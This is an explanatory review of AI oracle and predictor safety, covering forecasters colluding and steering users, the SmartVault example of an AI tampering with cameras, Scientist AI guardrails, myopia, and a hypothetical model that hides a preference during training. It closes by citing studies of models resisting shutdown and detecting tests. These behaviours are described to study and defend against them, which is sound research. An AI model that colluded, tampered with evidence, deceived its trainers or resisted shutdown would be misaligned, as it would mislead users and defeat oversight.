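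A second forecaster doesn't help if it makes the same error as the first. If both wrongly give option A a 1% chance of success, the user chooses B and never sees a result from A that could correct the error.

Two forecasters can also collude, because lying together doesn't change their combined score. If both have a reason outside the score to steer the user toward B, they can both report 0.01 for A and still score zero, as they would if both were honest. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the same lie would lower each one's score by 1.61. Each colluder has an incentive to betray the other, but that protects the user only if they act independently. Copies of one model might not, since each could predict that the other will do the same thing, and copying the first forecaster is the easiest way to get a second.

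Hudson tested the method with small neural networks and eight options, each with eight possible outcomes. The simulated user was more likely to take options with better forecasts. Training let each model learn how its forecasts changed the user's choice, which directly rewarded steering. Without the zero-sum score, models trained this way became very accurate about the option taken, but their accuracy across all the options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all the options and the user's results kept improving.

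In another test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward for influence. Training two slightly different predictions from the same model against each other reduced steering faster and by more. The experiment shows that the method can work when steering is rewarded, but not whether today's language models steer anyone. The simulated user also chose partly at random, which is an easier case than the one in Hudson's main theorem.

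### When the choice is itself evidence

An honest forecaster can still mislead a user who asks the wrong question. The user can ask "What happens given that we choose A?", which treats the choice as evidence, or "What happens if we choose A?", which treats it as an intervention, like the model's choice of box in the earlier example of the prize and the frog.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) illustrates the difference with a company chair who may fire the chief executive. Suppose that firing him would raise the share price from 100 to 105, but there is a 10% chance that the chair secretly wants to ruin him, in which case she will damage the company in other ways and lower the price by 40. A hostile chair has a 90% chance of firing him and an ordinary chair has a 10% chance, so investors who learn that she has fired him should raise their estimate of the chance that she is hostile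 from 10% to 50%.

| | He is fired | He stays |
|---|---|---|
| Expected price given the news of her choice | 85 | 99.5 |
| Expected price if the choice is set from outside | 101 | 96 |

Both rows are correct answers to different questions. Firing him helps by 5 points, but it looks harmful by 14.5 points if the firing is treated as evidence.

Records of past decisions often have the same problem. Dynomight notes that people with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, while randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk only a little. People with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. A model that predicts such records perfectly will reproduce the 56% figure, which is weak evidence about the effect of taking the vitamin.

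The gap disappears if the forecaster knows everything the choice depends on. A chair who knows she isn't hostile learns nothing about herself by firing someone. But if an oracle is certain that the user will take A, the probability of B is zero, and a prediction "given that we choose B" is undefined. The user has to ask about do(B) instead, and the oracle needs a causal model to answer.

### The dispute over decision markets

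Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) argued that such markets estimate non-causal probabilities, and Dynomight revived the objection in 2025 with an example about two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The market flips whichever coin has the more expensive contracts, pays $1 for each of its contracts if it lands heads, and refunds the contracts on the other coin. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, they should pay more for B than for A, because they will get $1 if B always lands heads and their money back if it doesn't.

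Somebody then ran this as a real market, and traders did bid B far above A. At the close, after the organiser had revealed B's nature, the prices were right. Dynomight replied with a version in which the market might close without warning. Each day, the organiser is equally likely to reveal B's nature or to close the market at once, and usually does neither. For traders who care only about expected profit, B's early price *U* satisfies

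U = ½(0.59 + 0.41U) + ½ × 0.59,

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes first, it flips the worse coin. The difference here is only one percentage point, but by the same calculation B would cost more than A as long as its chance of heads was above 43%.

*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (Hanson) accepts that both examples produce badly biased prices, and attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before somebody decides. It proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing decisions just before making them, and including "wait" as an option whenever the timing is uncertain. *Decision Selection Bias*, also by Hanson, suggests rolling two dice and deciding by a coin flip if both show one. Bets that count only in those cases would estimate the effect of the policy, because the result of a coin flip doesn't depend on inside information.

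Dynomight argues that no change to the payments can fix the problem as long as the market cancels some bets. Two traders may agree about the cases where their bets would stand but disagree about the cases where they would be refunded, and they will then make the same bids despite having different beliefs about the option. One commenter replied that the bias mainly affects options the market is unlikely to choose, because a trader has reason to stop buying if their own purchase would cause a bad option to be chosen. The market might then still rank the best option first, even if its other prices were wrong.

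The two sides largely agree on the mechanism and disagree about how often it matters. Hanson's conditions seem achievable for a committee that decides at a fixed hour using the prices alone. They're harder to meet in a government, where officials constantly receive information that traders don't have. Manipulation is another obstacle. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a policy's proposer can raise the price of a digital asset conditional on adoption without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals.

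A single AI oracle avoids part of this problem. It can give all its forecasts at once, and a fixed rule can determine the choice from them before new information arrives. The choice then reveals no information beyond what the oracle already had.

### Which decisions the forecasts can support

Conditional forecasts are most useful today for cheap, repeated choices, such as which wording of a health message to send. Organisations can assign the options at random, measure their effects and score every forecast against the results. The survey experiments described earlier are of this type. GPT-4's forecasts could help choose which messages to test but couldn't replace the tests.

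For a single important decision, such as a merger, the forecasts can be one input among several. Dynomight recommends treating conditional markets like observational statistics, and the same caution applies to a language model that learned from records of other people's choices. ForecastBench and Metaculus score predictions of events that somebody later observed, so good results there don't show how well a model predicts what a rejected option would have done. A user can ask which facts explain the difference between two forecasts and check whether those facts would change if someone imposed the choice.

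A model trained only on past events gets no reward for steering its users, so the more immediate risk is confusing what a choice is evidence of with what it causes. If its developers later train it on the results of decisions that its own forecasts guided, the training could reward steering. They would then need random choice or one of the other scoring methods, none of which has been shown to work for a capable model making high-stakes decisions.

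Irreversible choices are the hardest to support with forecasts. It would be irresponsible to release a dangerous pathogen even 1% of the time to encourage accurate forecasting. Hudson shows that random choice can be limited to options the user would be willing to take, but forecasts for the excluded options then go untested. A user could still reject any option whose forecast probability of harm exceeds a fixed threshold, but would have to trust an untested forecast.

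## Predicting whether a statement is true

A forecast that nobody can test is useful only if it reflects the evidence about the world, and predicted text may reflect something else. Suppose a manufacturer publishes a report on whether its new battery can catch fire. A model could predict what the manufacturer claims in the report, what engineers will conclude after reading it, or whether the battery can catch fire. The manufacturer and the engineers may both say it can't when it can. Training on text teaches a model to predict what documents contain, and training on people's ratings pushes it towards predicting what readers will conclude.

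Forecasting questions avoid this gap because what happens eventually settles the answer, regardless of what people wrote. Many statements have no outcome that will settle them on a fixed date, such as claims that a long argument is sound, that an official took a bribe, or that a program contains a well-hidden flaw. Developers can train a model on people's true-or-false labels for such statements, but the labels only record what the labellers believed.

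### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to make a model report facts that it has worked out but people can't check. In their example, an AI operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a planned sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. A video can look good even if the sequence replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

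If the predictor accurately predicts the video from a camera that no longer shows the room, its calculations must somehow represent the tampering. Developers might therefore attach a "reporter", a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They could train the reporter on simple cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens, and hope it also answers honestly in complicated cases.

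Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they have the same loss. But if the AI loses the diamond in a way that leaves the video unchanged, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it's still there.

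Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect translator's answers conflict with 10 labels, while a perfect simulator's match them all, so training favours the simulator. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because the AI might still be searching for plans that fool its users.

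Their argument shows that good answers to checkable questions are weak evidence about answers to questions that can't be checked, for the same reason that a low loss is weak evidence about prompts that never occur in training. It doesn't show that real networks become human simulators, because they deliberately look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail. Astral Codex Ten points out that if a language model's training answers contain no mistakes, training doesn't favor the truth over whatever the questioner thinks is true. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

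Training must bear on the questions people will ask. A target that relies on human labels doesn't meet this condition, at least where people can't check the answers. A better target would treat "X is true" and "people would say X" as separate quantities from the start.

### Statements as variables

Scientist AI is an attempt to build a predictor with such a target. Bengio and colleagues describe the world with a vast number of variables, each named by a statement and equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" names one of these variables. "Hello!" doesn't, because it is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" does.

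The system starts with a prior over causal models, which are programs that calculate each variable from its causes and some random noise. One suitable prior gives more weight to shorter programs, like the universal priors described earlier. Conditioning the prior on a fixed dataset *D* gives the posterior. If someone asks about a statement *y* in a context *x*, the right answer is

P(y | x, D),

the probability that *y* is true given *x* and everything in the dataset.

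A calculation determines the correct answer, so there is one even when *y* concerns something nobody can observe, such as a person's intentions. But the answer can follow correctly from the data and still be wrong about the world. If all the evidence in the dataset implicates an innocent suspect, a perfect Predictor will give a high probability that this person is guilty. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates the posterior and its answers don't depend on the effects they would have, so an honest Predictor can still be mistaken.

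### Recording claims without accepting them

The dataset contains factual records and communication acts. Factual records are for direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something, along with where and when. The Flat Earth Society's FAQ, for example, claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record as true that the FAQ made this claim in 2025, but leave open whether the claim itself is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company made the statement, but it doesn't settle whether the product is safe.

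Bengio and colleagues call this sorting "contextualization". By itself, it would only produce a predictor of who says what. They therefore also require the system, whenever a record shows that author A wrote X, to consider the statement "X is true" as a hidden variable, which the dataset doesn't contain but which could help explain the record.

Suppose X has a prior probability of 0.5, and A would assert X with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. After A writes X, the probability that X is true is

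0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

The denominator, 0.55, is the probability that A would write X at all. A text predictor is trained to estimate only this number, while the Scientist AI Predictor must also estimate the 0.73.

If a second, independent source with the same record of reliability also asserts X, the probability rises to 0.88, but if the second source merely copied the first, the probability stays at 0.73. The company's assurance that its own product is safe may be very weak evidence. If the company would call the product safe with a probability of 0.99 when it is safe and 0.95 when it isn't, its statement raises a probability of 0.5 only to 0.51. A text predictor might repeat the assurance, because many documents do.

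### The Explainer

"X is true" is usually only one of many hidden statements that could matter. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes others and can also propose how the statements depend on each other. The Predictor then estimates the probability that each statement is true.

Suppose the question is whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the trial assigned patients at random". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.6. It estimates that the drug works with a probability of 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.5 if it's false. The combined answer is

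0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

If the Predictor's immediate answer was 0.9, its four numbers are inconsistent, which training penalises. The system can average over several sets of proposed statements and show those statements to the user as its explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare such an explanation to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a first impression would.

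The hidden statements also matter in training, because the Predictor can better predict the record "A wrote X" if it has a good estimate of whether X is true. Training on each record can therefore improve its estimates of facts that no record states. In the SmartVault, by contrast, only people's labels indicated what the reporter's answers should mean.

### The argument that the answers will be accurate

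Training minimises an error that is zero only when the Predictor's answers match the posterior, so with unlimited computing power the Predictor should reach the posterior. In practice, what matters is how it behaves before then.

Bengio and colleagues are most concerned about confident mistakes. With a tolerance of 0.1, a confident mistake is an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. Every such answer differs from the posterior by more than 0.05, so if errors of that size become rare as training continues, confident mistakes must become rare too.

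This proof is valid, but it assumes that errors shrink on the questions people will actually ask, which is the hardest part to establish. Even if that assumption holds, an unusual question could get a confident wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues compare this to well-established scientific theories that fail in experiments under previously untested conditions.

The argument also relies on the hidden statements meaning what they appear to mean. Bengio and colleagues expect this because facts are good explanations of what people say. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world, and one fact, such as a property of a chemical compound, can explain what many sources say in many contexts. Facts also have to be consistent with each other, whereas accurate records of what two people said can contain contradictory claims.

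But the calculation that gave 0.73 would fit the record equally well if the hidden variable stood for "experts believe X". An author might assert X with probability 0.8 if experts believe it and 0.3 if they don't. This is the human simulator problem again. Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement's meaning depends on everything it has to explain, including measurements, translations, contradictions and logical consequences. If a bridge collapses even though every engineer called it safe, the collapse is evidence that the bridge was unsafe, but not that the engineers believed it was unsafe.

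The reply is convincing where the dataset contains such conflicts between belief and fact. It's weaker for claims whose truth has never affected any measurement. For those claims, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor's answer to reflect uncertainty about what the statement means. This would be honest, but it would give the user little information about the questions people can't already check.

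### Using the answers to block harmful actions

A guardrail can use such probabilities to check an answer before the system releases it, or an action before another AI carries it out. People define a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer and if the system withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the event's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a fixed threshold.

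Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01. The log-odds rise by

ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.001/0.999) = −4.60 + 6.91 = 2.31.

With a threshold of 2, the guardrail would withhold the answer. On this scale, a rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred is slightly larger than a rise from 50% to 90%, which is 2.20. The rule is therefore sensitive to small probabilities of disaster, which a rule based on percentage-point differences would almost ignore.

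Ambiguity about what counts as harm makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose the Predictor assigns a 10% chance that the users meant a strict definition, under which releasing the answer has a 20% chance of causing harm, and a 90% chance that they meant a looser one, under which the chance of harm is 0.1%. The overall probability of harm is then about 2.1%. If the probability of harm without the answer is 0.1% under either definition, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 3.1, and the guardrail withholds it even though the users probably meant the looser definition.

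Lu and Bengio describe the same check for an agent that is about to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service, or introduce a new weakness. Fixed rules would then determine whether the installation is allowed, sent to a person for approval, or blocked.

The comparison assumes that doing nothing is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this can be false, in which case the threshold needs a separate analysis. For instance, if a hospital asks whether two drugs are dangerous together, not answering could also harm the patient.

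The risks from many harmless-looking answers can also add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1. Every answer passes, but if the effects add, 50 of them raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore must also assume that the total risk stays acceptable when the Predictor is perfectly honest. They suggest dividing a risk budget for the whole deployment among the answers, but leave the details to later work.

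Someone must also define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They say theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because the Predictor isn't trained to avoid the event and only the guardrail uses the definition. This gives the Predictor less incentive to exploit flaws in the definition, but an agent whose actions the guardrail checks could still look for harmful actions that the definition misses.

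### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

The posterior averages over many theories of how the world works, and the average can hide one theory's prediction of serious harm. For example, three theories might all fit the data but predict different outcomes for the same action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
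| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The average probability of harm is 0.16, but if C is the true theory, the real probability is 0.9. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an estimate that the true probability won't exceed. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's probability of harm. Here that theory is C, so the estimate is 0.9.

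The first result is for observations that are independent draws from one unchanging source. If the true theory is among the candidates, its posterior eventually becomes and remains the highest. From then on, the chosen theory's posterior is no larger than the true theory's, but its product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's, so the estimate is never too low.

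We can't tell from the guarantee when that point arrives. If theory A put the probability of harm at 0.5, its product would be the largest, at 0.30, and the method would return 0.5. That estimate would be too low if C were true, because C isn't yet the most probable theory.

The second result covers data that change over time, such as the experience of an agent that is still learning. The method ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. It then reports the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept. With *α* = 0.2, it keeps A and B but drops C, which has only 0.1 of the total, and reports a probability of harm of 0.2. With *α* = 0.05, it also keeps C and reports 0.9.

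If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the reported number is high enough at every point in time. This is because the true theory's posterior has a probability of at most *δ* of ever falling below *δ* times its prior. But nobody knows the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. If that prior is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires an *α* below one in a hundred million, and with an *α* that small the method will keep some very strange theories.

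Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. An agent tried to get high payouts in up to 25 turns, but the machine exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. The agent had to infer from the payouts which of 1,024 theories about the machine was true. Over 10,000 games, the second guardrail with a very small *α* rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With a large *α*, it rarely intervened, and it usually underestimated the danger of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With intermediate values of *α*, it performed much like a simple guardrail that used the average over all theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

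Even a guardrail with the true theory failed when it allowed too much risk per turn. A 10% chance of an explosion on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion over the game.

The experiment shows that the guarantee can remove nearly all of the agent's usefulness, even in a tiny world where the calculations are exact. A real system would have to approximate the posterior and search for a cautious theory every time it acted. Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems, and also ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

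### When the record of harm is wrong

The 2024 paper also contains a version of the SmartVault problem. Suppose the harm variable means "harm occurred" in one theory and "the system recorded harm" in another, and the theories agree about everything else. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data, so more data doesn't change their relative probabilities. If somebody tampers with the recording, the data will fit the second theory better, and the posterior will move towards the wrong definition of harm.

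Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing which theory is right. If *α* is small enough, the cautious method will very probably keep both theories until the recording first fails. If tampering is harmful under the first theory, the method assigns a high risk to any action that would tamper with the recording, and the guardrail can block that action before the data become misleading.

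This is an advantage of using the most worrying plausible theory instead of the average. But the theory about real harm has to be among the candidates, have enough prior weight, and count tampering as harm. The method also can't reliably recover once tampering has happened.

### Sorting the world's text

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Such an algorithm would have to identify who is speaking in an enormous amount of text, including quotations within quotations, irony and unsigned pages. Developers would probably use a language model for this, and its mistakes would enter the dataset.

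The worst mistake would be to file a false claim as a fact. The posterior is conditional on the dataset, so anything filed as a fact has a probability of 1, and contrary evidence can't lower it. Bengio and colleagues therefore make communication acts the default and recommend checks that flag suspicious records. Separating facts from communication acts still requires judgement. They give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact, but also say that published scientific theories should count as communication acts.

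A strict boundary leaves few facts in many fields. Proofs and instruments can establish facts in mathematics and laboratory science, but most of what people know about history or politics comes from other people's accounts. The Predictor might learn the difference between "X is true" and "A wrote X" in physics and then fail to apply it to the causes of a war. Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden statements train it to make this distinction in every field, because each claim about the war comes with a variable for whether the claim is true. They say the assumption that this works needs empirical testing.

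### Claims without a settled truth

Some statements may not be true or false at all. Bengio and colleagues mention "torture is wrong", which some philosophers think expresses an attitude rather than describing anything. The dataset avoids this dispute by recording that a person said it, a fact everyone can accept. But that record doesn't tell a user whether torture is wrong. Bengio and colleagues say that even if moral statements have definite truth values, their system is not guaranteed to find them. They limit their argument about accuracy to statements with definite truth values.

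Vague claims such as "the economy is doing badly" cause a similar difficulty, and making them precise can change the question, as it does in forecasting. This also affects the guardrail, because whether an event counts as harmful often depends on values as well as facts.

### What the Predictor can't put into words

Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If the Predictor relies on a fact that it can express in language, the fact should appear among the Explainer's statements, where people can inspect it. A misleading explanation should also produce probabilities that contradict each other, which training penalises.

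However, a neural network can contain information that none of these statements express. An explanation might then be consistent and plausible without describing what determined the answer. The SmartVault's predictor could likewise represent a form of tampering that people have no words for. Bengio and colleagues argue that such hidden information could cause serious harm only by producing many coordinated errors, and that their training method makes this unlikely. That argument concerns the system's safety, which is discussed later, and it could hold even if some individual answers were false.

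### Cost and progress so far

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assess an earlier version of Scientist AI alongside six other approaches to alignment. Their main objection is that a system trained in this way would probably be much less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have strong incentives to use something else. They also doubt that restricting a very capable system to prediction is enough to make it safe, because goal-directed behaviour might emerge anyway, and a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people even without such behaviour.

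Even so, Dung and Mai consider the proposal promising because it shares few weaknesses with the usual methods. They examine seven general ways a method can fail, and RLHF is vulnerable to five of them, including the case where a system only pretends to share human goals. They think Scientist AI avoids that failure, and that it may be easier for publicly funded projects to pay for than for companies. Their assessment is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. It doesn't examine whether the Predictor's answers would be true.

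The 2026 paper on Scientist AI also reports no experiments. Later that year, Lu and Bengio still described the proposal as a set of design requirements. They presented the Predictor as one safeguard alongside ordinary software controls, independent checks and monitoring, so that people wouldn't have to rely on its answers alone.

Researchers could test some of the assumptions before building the whole system. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about pairs of statements that differ only in whether they assert a claim or report that somebody made it. They also suggest checking whether rewording or translating a question changes the answer. The full design requires training a Predictor from scratch, but they say retraining an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence.

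A harder test would use claims that nearly everyone believed until new evidence refuted them. Researchers could train a Predictor only on records from before the refutation, as others have done with historical language models, and compare its probability for the claim with its estimate of how many experts would endorse it. If the two always matched, the Predictor might have learned to predict what experts believe rather than what is true. But they could also match because the evidence available at the time supported the mistaken view, so the most informative cases would be those where the record already included measurements that contradicted the experts.

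## Which safety properties come from restricting a model to prediction

Dung and Mai question whether restricting a very capable system to prediction would make it safe. Their doubt is hard to assess without knowing which safety properties the restriction is meant to provide. People who favour it have several in mind, and an oracle can have one without the others.

The common worry is that an oracle might use its answers to make the world easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes point out that life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. They would like an oracle to be consequence-blind, which means that it ignores every effect of its prediction when choosing it. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it has no incentive to influence anyone.

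A consequence-blind oracle can still predict the consequences of events, such as how a market crash would affect pensions, and its model of the world can include the fact that people consult forecasting machines. It leaves out only the link between its current answer and what happens afterwards. Each of the other properties removes part of that link.

| Property | What the oracle disregards | What it might still do |
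|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Effects on its other predictions | Choose an answer that makes itself come true |
| Purely causal reasoning | What its answer implies about the answers of similar systems | Influence events directly |
| Scoring at the time of prediction | Later chances to make an earlier answer come true | Choose an answer for its expected effect |
| Consequence-blindness | Every effect of its answer | Make honest mistakes, or predict what a dangerous person would write |

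### What myopia rules out

A myopic oracle optimises only its current prediction, whereas a non-myopic oracle might optimise its total score over all the questions it will ever answer. If its score for each question is 1 minus the Brier score, almost every question raises its total, so it benefits when people ask many easy ones. If its score is the negative of the Brier score, no question can raise its total, so it does best when people stop asking. The two scores differ by a constant and reward the same forecast on any single question, but they give a non-myopic oracle opposite incentives to manipulate its users. Rubi and Johannes warn that such an oracle might sacrifice accuracy now to get higher-scoring questions later.

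Predicting an imaginary world doesn't remove this motive. A counterfactual oracle with a good model of the real world could distort its description of the imaginary one to influence what people ask next. Rubi and Johannes compare the oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight, who knows the fight is fictional but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends.

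A myopic oracle can still choose among self-fulfilling answers to a single question. In the concert example, either 80% or 30% would be correct once announced. An oracle that maximizes only its score on that question would still choose 80%, which would make a sell-out much more likely than announcing 30%.

Rubi and Johannes argue that this may be less dangerous than it sounds. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true through the actions of people who read it, and they usually won't take those actions if they can see that the result will be bad for them. The exceptions are cases where readers can't see the harm, or where each person acts sensibly but everyone suffers, as when investors sell because they have read that prices will fall. Rubi and Johannes think myopia is probably necessary for a safe oracle and may be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous self-fulfilling predictions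 turn out to be.

Some researchers would define myopia by time, so that the oracle's objective covers only the next hour, for example. This definition is awkward for forecasting. If the objective includes how good unresolved forecasts look at the end of the hour, the oracle has an incentive to influence how they look immediately. If it includes only forecasts that resolve within the hour, the oracle has no incentive to answer questions about next year well.

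### How reasoning about copies can undo myopia

A causal oracle considers the effects of its own answer and treats the answers of other systems as fixed. An acausal oracle also considers what its answer reveals about systems that reason the same way. An exact copy of the oracle facing the same choice will make the same decision, even though neither can affect the other.

Suppose ten copies of a myopic oracle each answer one question, and all ten questions are still open when the answers come out. Each copy can distort its answer slightly. This lowers its own expected score by 0.05, but makes each of the other nine outcomes easier to predict, which raises the score on each of those questions by 0.02. A causal oracle takes the other nine answers as fixed. Distorting its own answer would only cost it 0.05, so it answers honestly. An acausal oracle reasons that if it distorts its answer, the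 other nine will too, and its own score will change by

−0.05 + 9 × 0.02 = +0.13.

It therefore distorts its answer, even though its objective covers only its own question. Rubi and Johannes expect acausal oracles to be better at slow, subtle manipulation for this reason, and causal ones to be more likely to make an obvious self-fulfilling prediction at a critical moment.

Treutlein describes an extreme case in which a text can break into a language model's training process and replace all later training examples with itself. If the model predicts this text, that is evidence that its nearly identical earlier versions did the same, in which case the text is the most likely next example and the prediction is accurate. His numbered groups of models, described earlier, are meant to block this reasoning, because the first group would not benefit from coordinating with later ones.

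The choice between foresight and hindsight matters when an oracle has a second chance to affect the outcome. Suppose it tells a manager that a project has an 80% chance of finishing late, and a week later the manager asks how to speed the project up. If the oracle is optimized to be right in hindsight, it can improve its score by giving bad advice, because a delay would make its forecast more accurate. This incentive disappears if the oracle is optimized only for its expected score at the time of the forecast.

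### Why training cannot tell these policies apart

If the training questions are about events that have already happened, no answer can change an outcome, attract easier questions or help a copy. The honest forecaster, the score-maximiser and the acausal schemer would therefore give the same answers and have the same loss, so training could not distinguish between them. The experiments with artificial languages described earlier showed the same problem on a small scale. Training the oracle on past events does not test the cases in which people act on its answers, which are the cases that matter for safety.

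Rubi and Johannes argue that training may still favour honest reporting because it is simpler. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%. An honest forecaster works out this figure and reports it, while a score-maximiser works it out and then searches for the report with the best expected score. Under a proper scoring rule and with a fixed outcome, the search always returns 70%. The extra step takes up part of the network without improving the score, so an inductive bias towards simpler calculations would favour leaving it out.

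This is a good reason to expect honesty from a forecaster trained only on past events, but it depends on the network's inductive bias, not its loss. It also weakens if later training rewards the extra step. For instance, when people rate the answers, working out which report will please them can raise the reward. And when several answers would be self-fulfilling, something other than honesty has to determine which one the forecaster gives.

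Readers of Rubi and Johannes's post disagreed about how much to worry that oracles might not be myopic. One commenter thought they would obviously be myopic by default and wondered why anyone would discuss the alternatives at such length. One of the two writers agreed that myopia was more likely than not under the training they had described. But nothing in that training pushes towards it, and at the time nobody could guarantee it or test for it. Another commenter warned that myopia is easy to lose in practice, for example through RLHF. Another reply distinguished a system that predicts how a plan would turn out from one that imitates people, and argued that a network trained to imitate something non-myopic is unlikely to be myopic itself.

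The last objection is a serious one for language models, since people plan ahead and a model of their writing has to reflect this.

### The model and the characters it predicts

Suppose the prompt is the opening of a swindler's letter to a rich widow. A good predictor continues it with a persuasive lie that sets up a request for money three pages later. The swindler is planning and deceiving, but the model may only be producing likely words. If the next prompt is a recipe, the same model continues the recipe and the swindler no longer appears. Researchers call the model the simulator and the characters it produces simulacra.

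*Conditioning Predictive Models* assumes a myopic model, one that never makes an early output worse in order to make later ones easier to predict. A myopic model can still predict a far-sighted character. It would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

This distinction helps identify where a goal comes from, but it doesn't protect the reader. The widow loses the same amount of money whether the model or only the character meant to deceive her. Treutlein also worries that a very capable character might realize it exists only in a simulation and write text that manipulates people or breaks into computers. The model could have every property in the table above while this happened.

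Users therefore have to control which character they get as well as what the model itself is like. The experiment by Tice and colleagues described earlier suggests that training data give developers some control over the character. The same concern applies when a model reasons in writing before it answers. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, users can trust that reasoning only if they believe the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner at every step.

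### How myopia would expose a misplaced preference

Treutlein illustrates the main benefit of myopia with a model that acquires a preference for writing the word "banana" while learning to predict texts about fruit. If the model is myopic, it acts on this preference immediately, even in texts about tax law. Suppose it gives "banana" a probability of 1% where the correct figure is 0.01%. This adds about 0.0095 to the average loss per token on nearly all ordinary text, so training has a strong and constant signal to remove the preference.

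A non-myopic model that prefers to write "banana" could reason that if it overuses the word now, training will remove the preference and it will write the word less in the future. It may therefore behave perfectly until it is powerful enough to spread the word throughout the world's text. It might even omit the word where it belongs so that training strengthens the preference. The loss would not reveal this plan, and a model with a much more dangerous preference could reason the same way.

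Myopia is thus meant to be a safety margin. A model would have to stop being myopic before it could start to deceive, and developers who monitored for that change could step in. But Treutlein doubts that the margin is wide enough. A model might be myopic only because it hasn't yet worked out that there will be more training steps. If it can already plan, it could become deceptive as soon as it works this out, and then hide the change. A myopic model might also exploit a security flaw to lower its current loss, since this requires no concern for the future.

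He considers a stricter condition, that the model's preferences should cover only its own outputs and not their effects. A model that prefers to output "banana" would write the word but never plan to make other people write it. To become deceptive, it would first have to learn both that it affects the world and that its future outputs matter, which should give developers more warning.

However, a language model already contains most of what it would need to plan and deceive on its own behalf, because it has to represent scheming and deceit to predict human writing. Treutlein thinks this could prevent any safety margin from working. How much a real network would have to change to start using these abilities for itself is an empirical question that his argument does not settle.

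### Tests of planning and deception

Bengio and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which AI systems behaved deceptively or tried to preserve themselves. One of the most recent, by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), found that some leading models resisted being shut down when they had unfinished tasks. Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) found that language models can recognise dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, when it is applied to them. This could help a model tell whether it is in training, which the patient version of the banana-lover would need to know. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied models that detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

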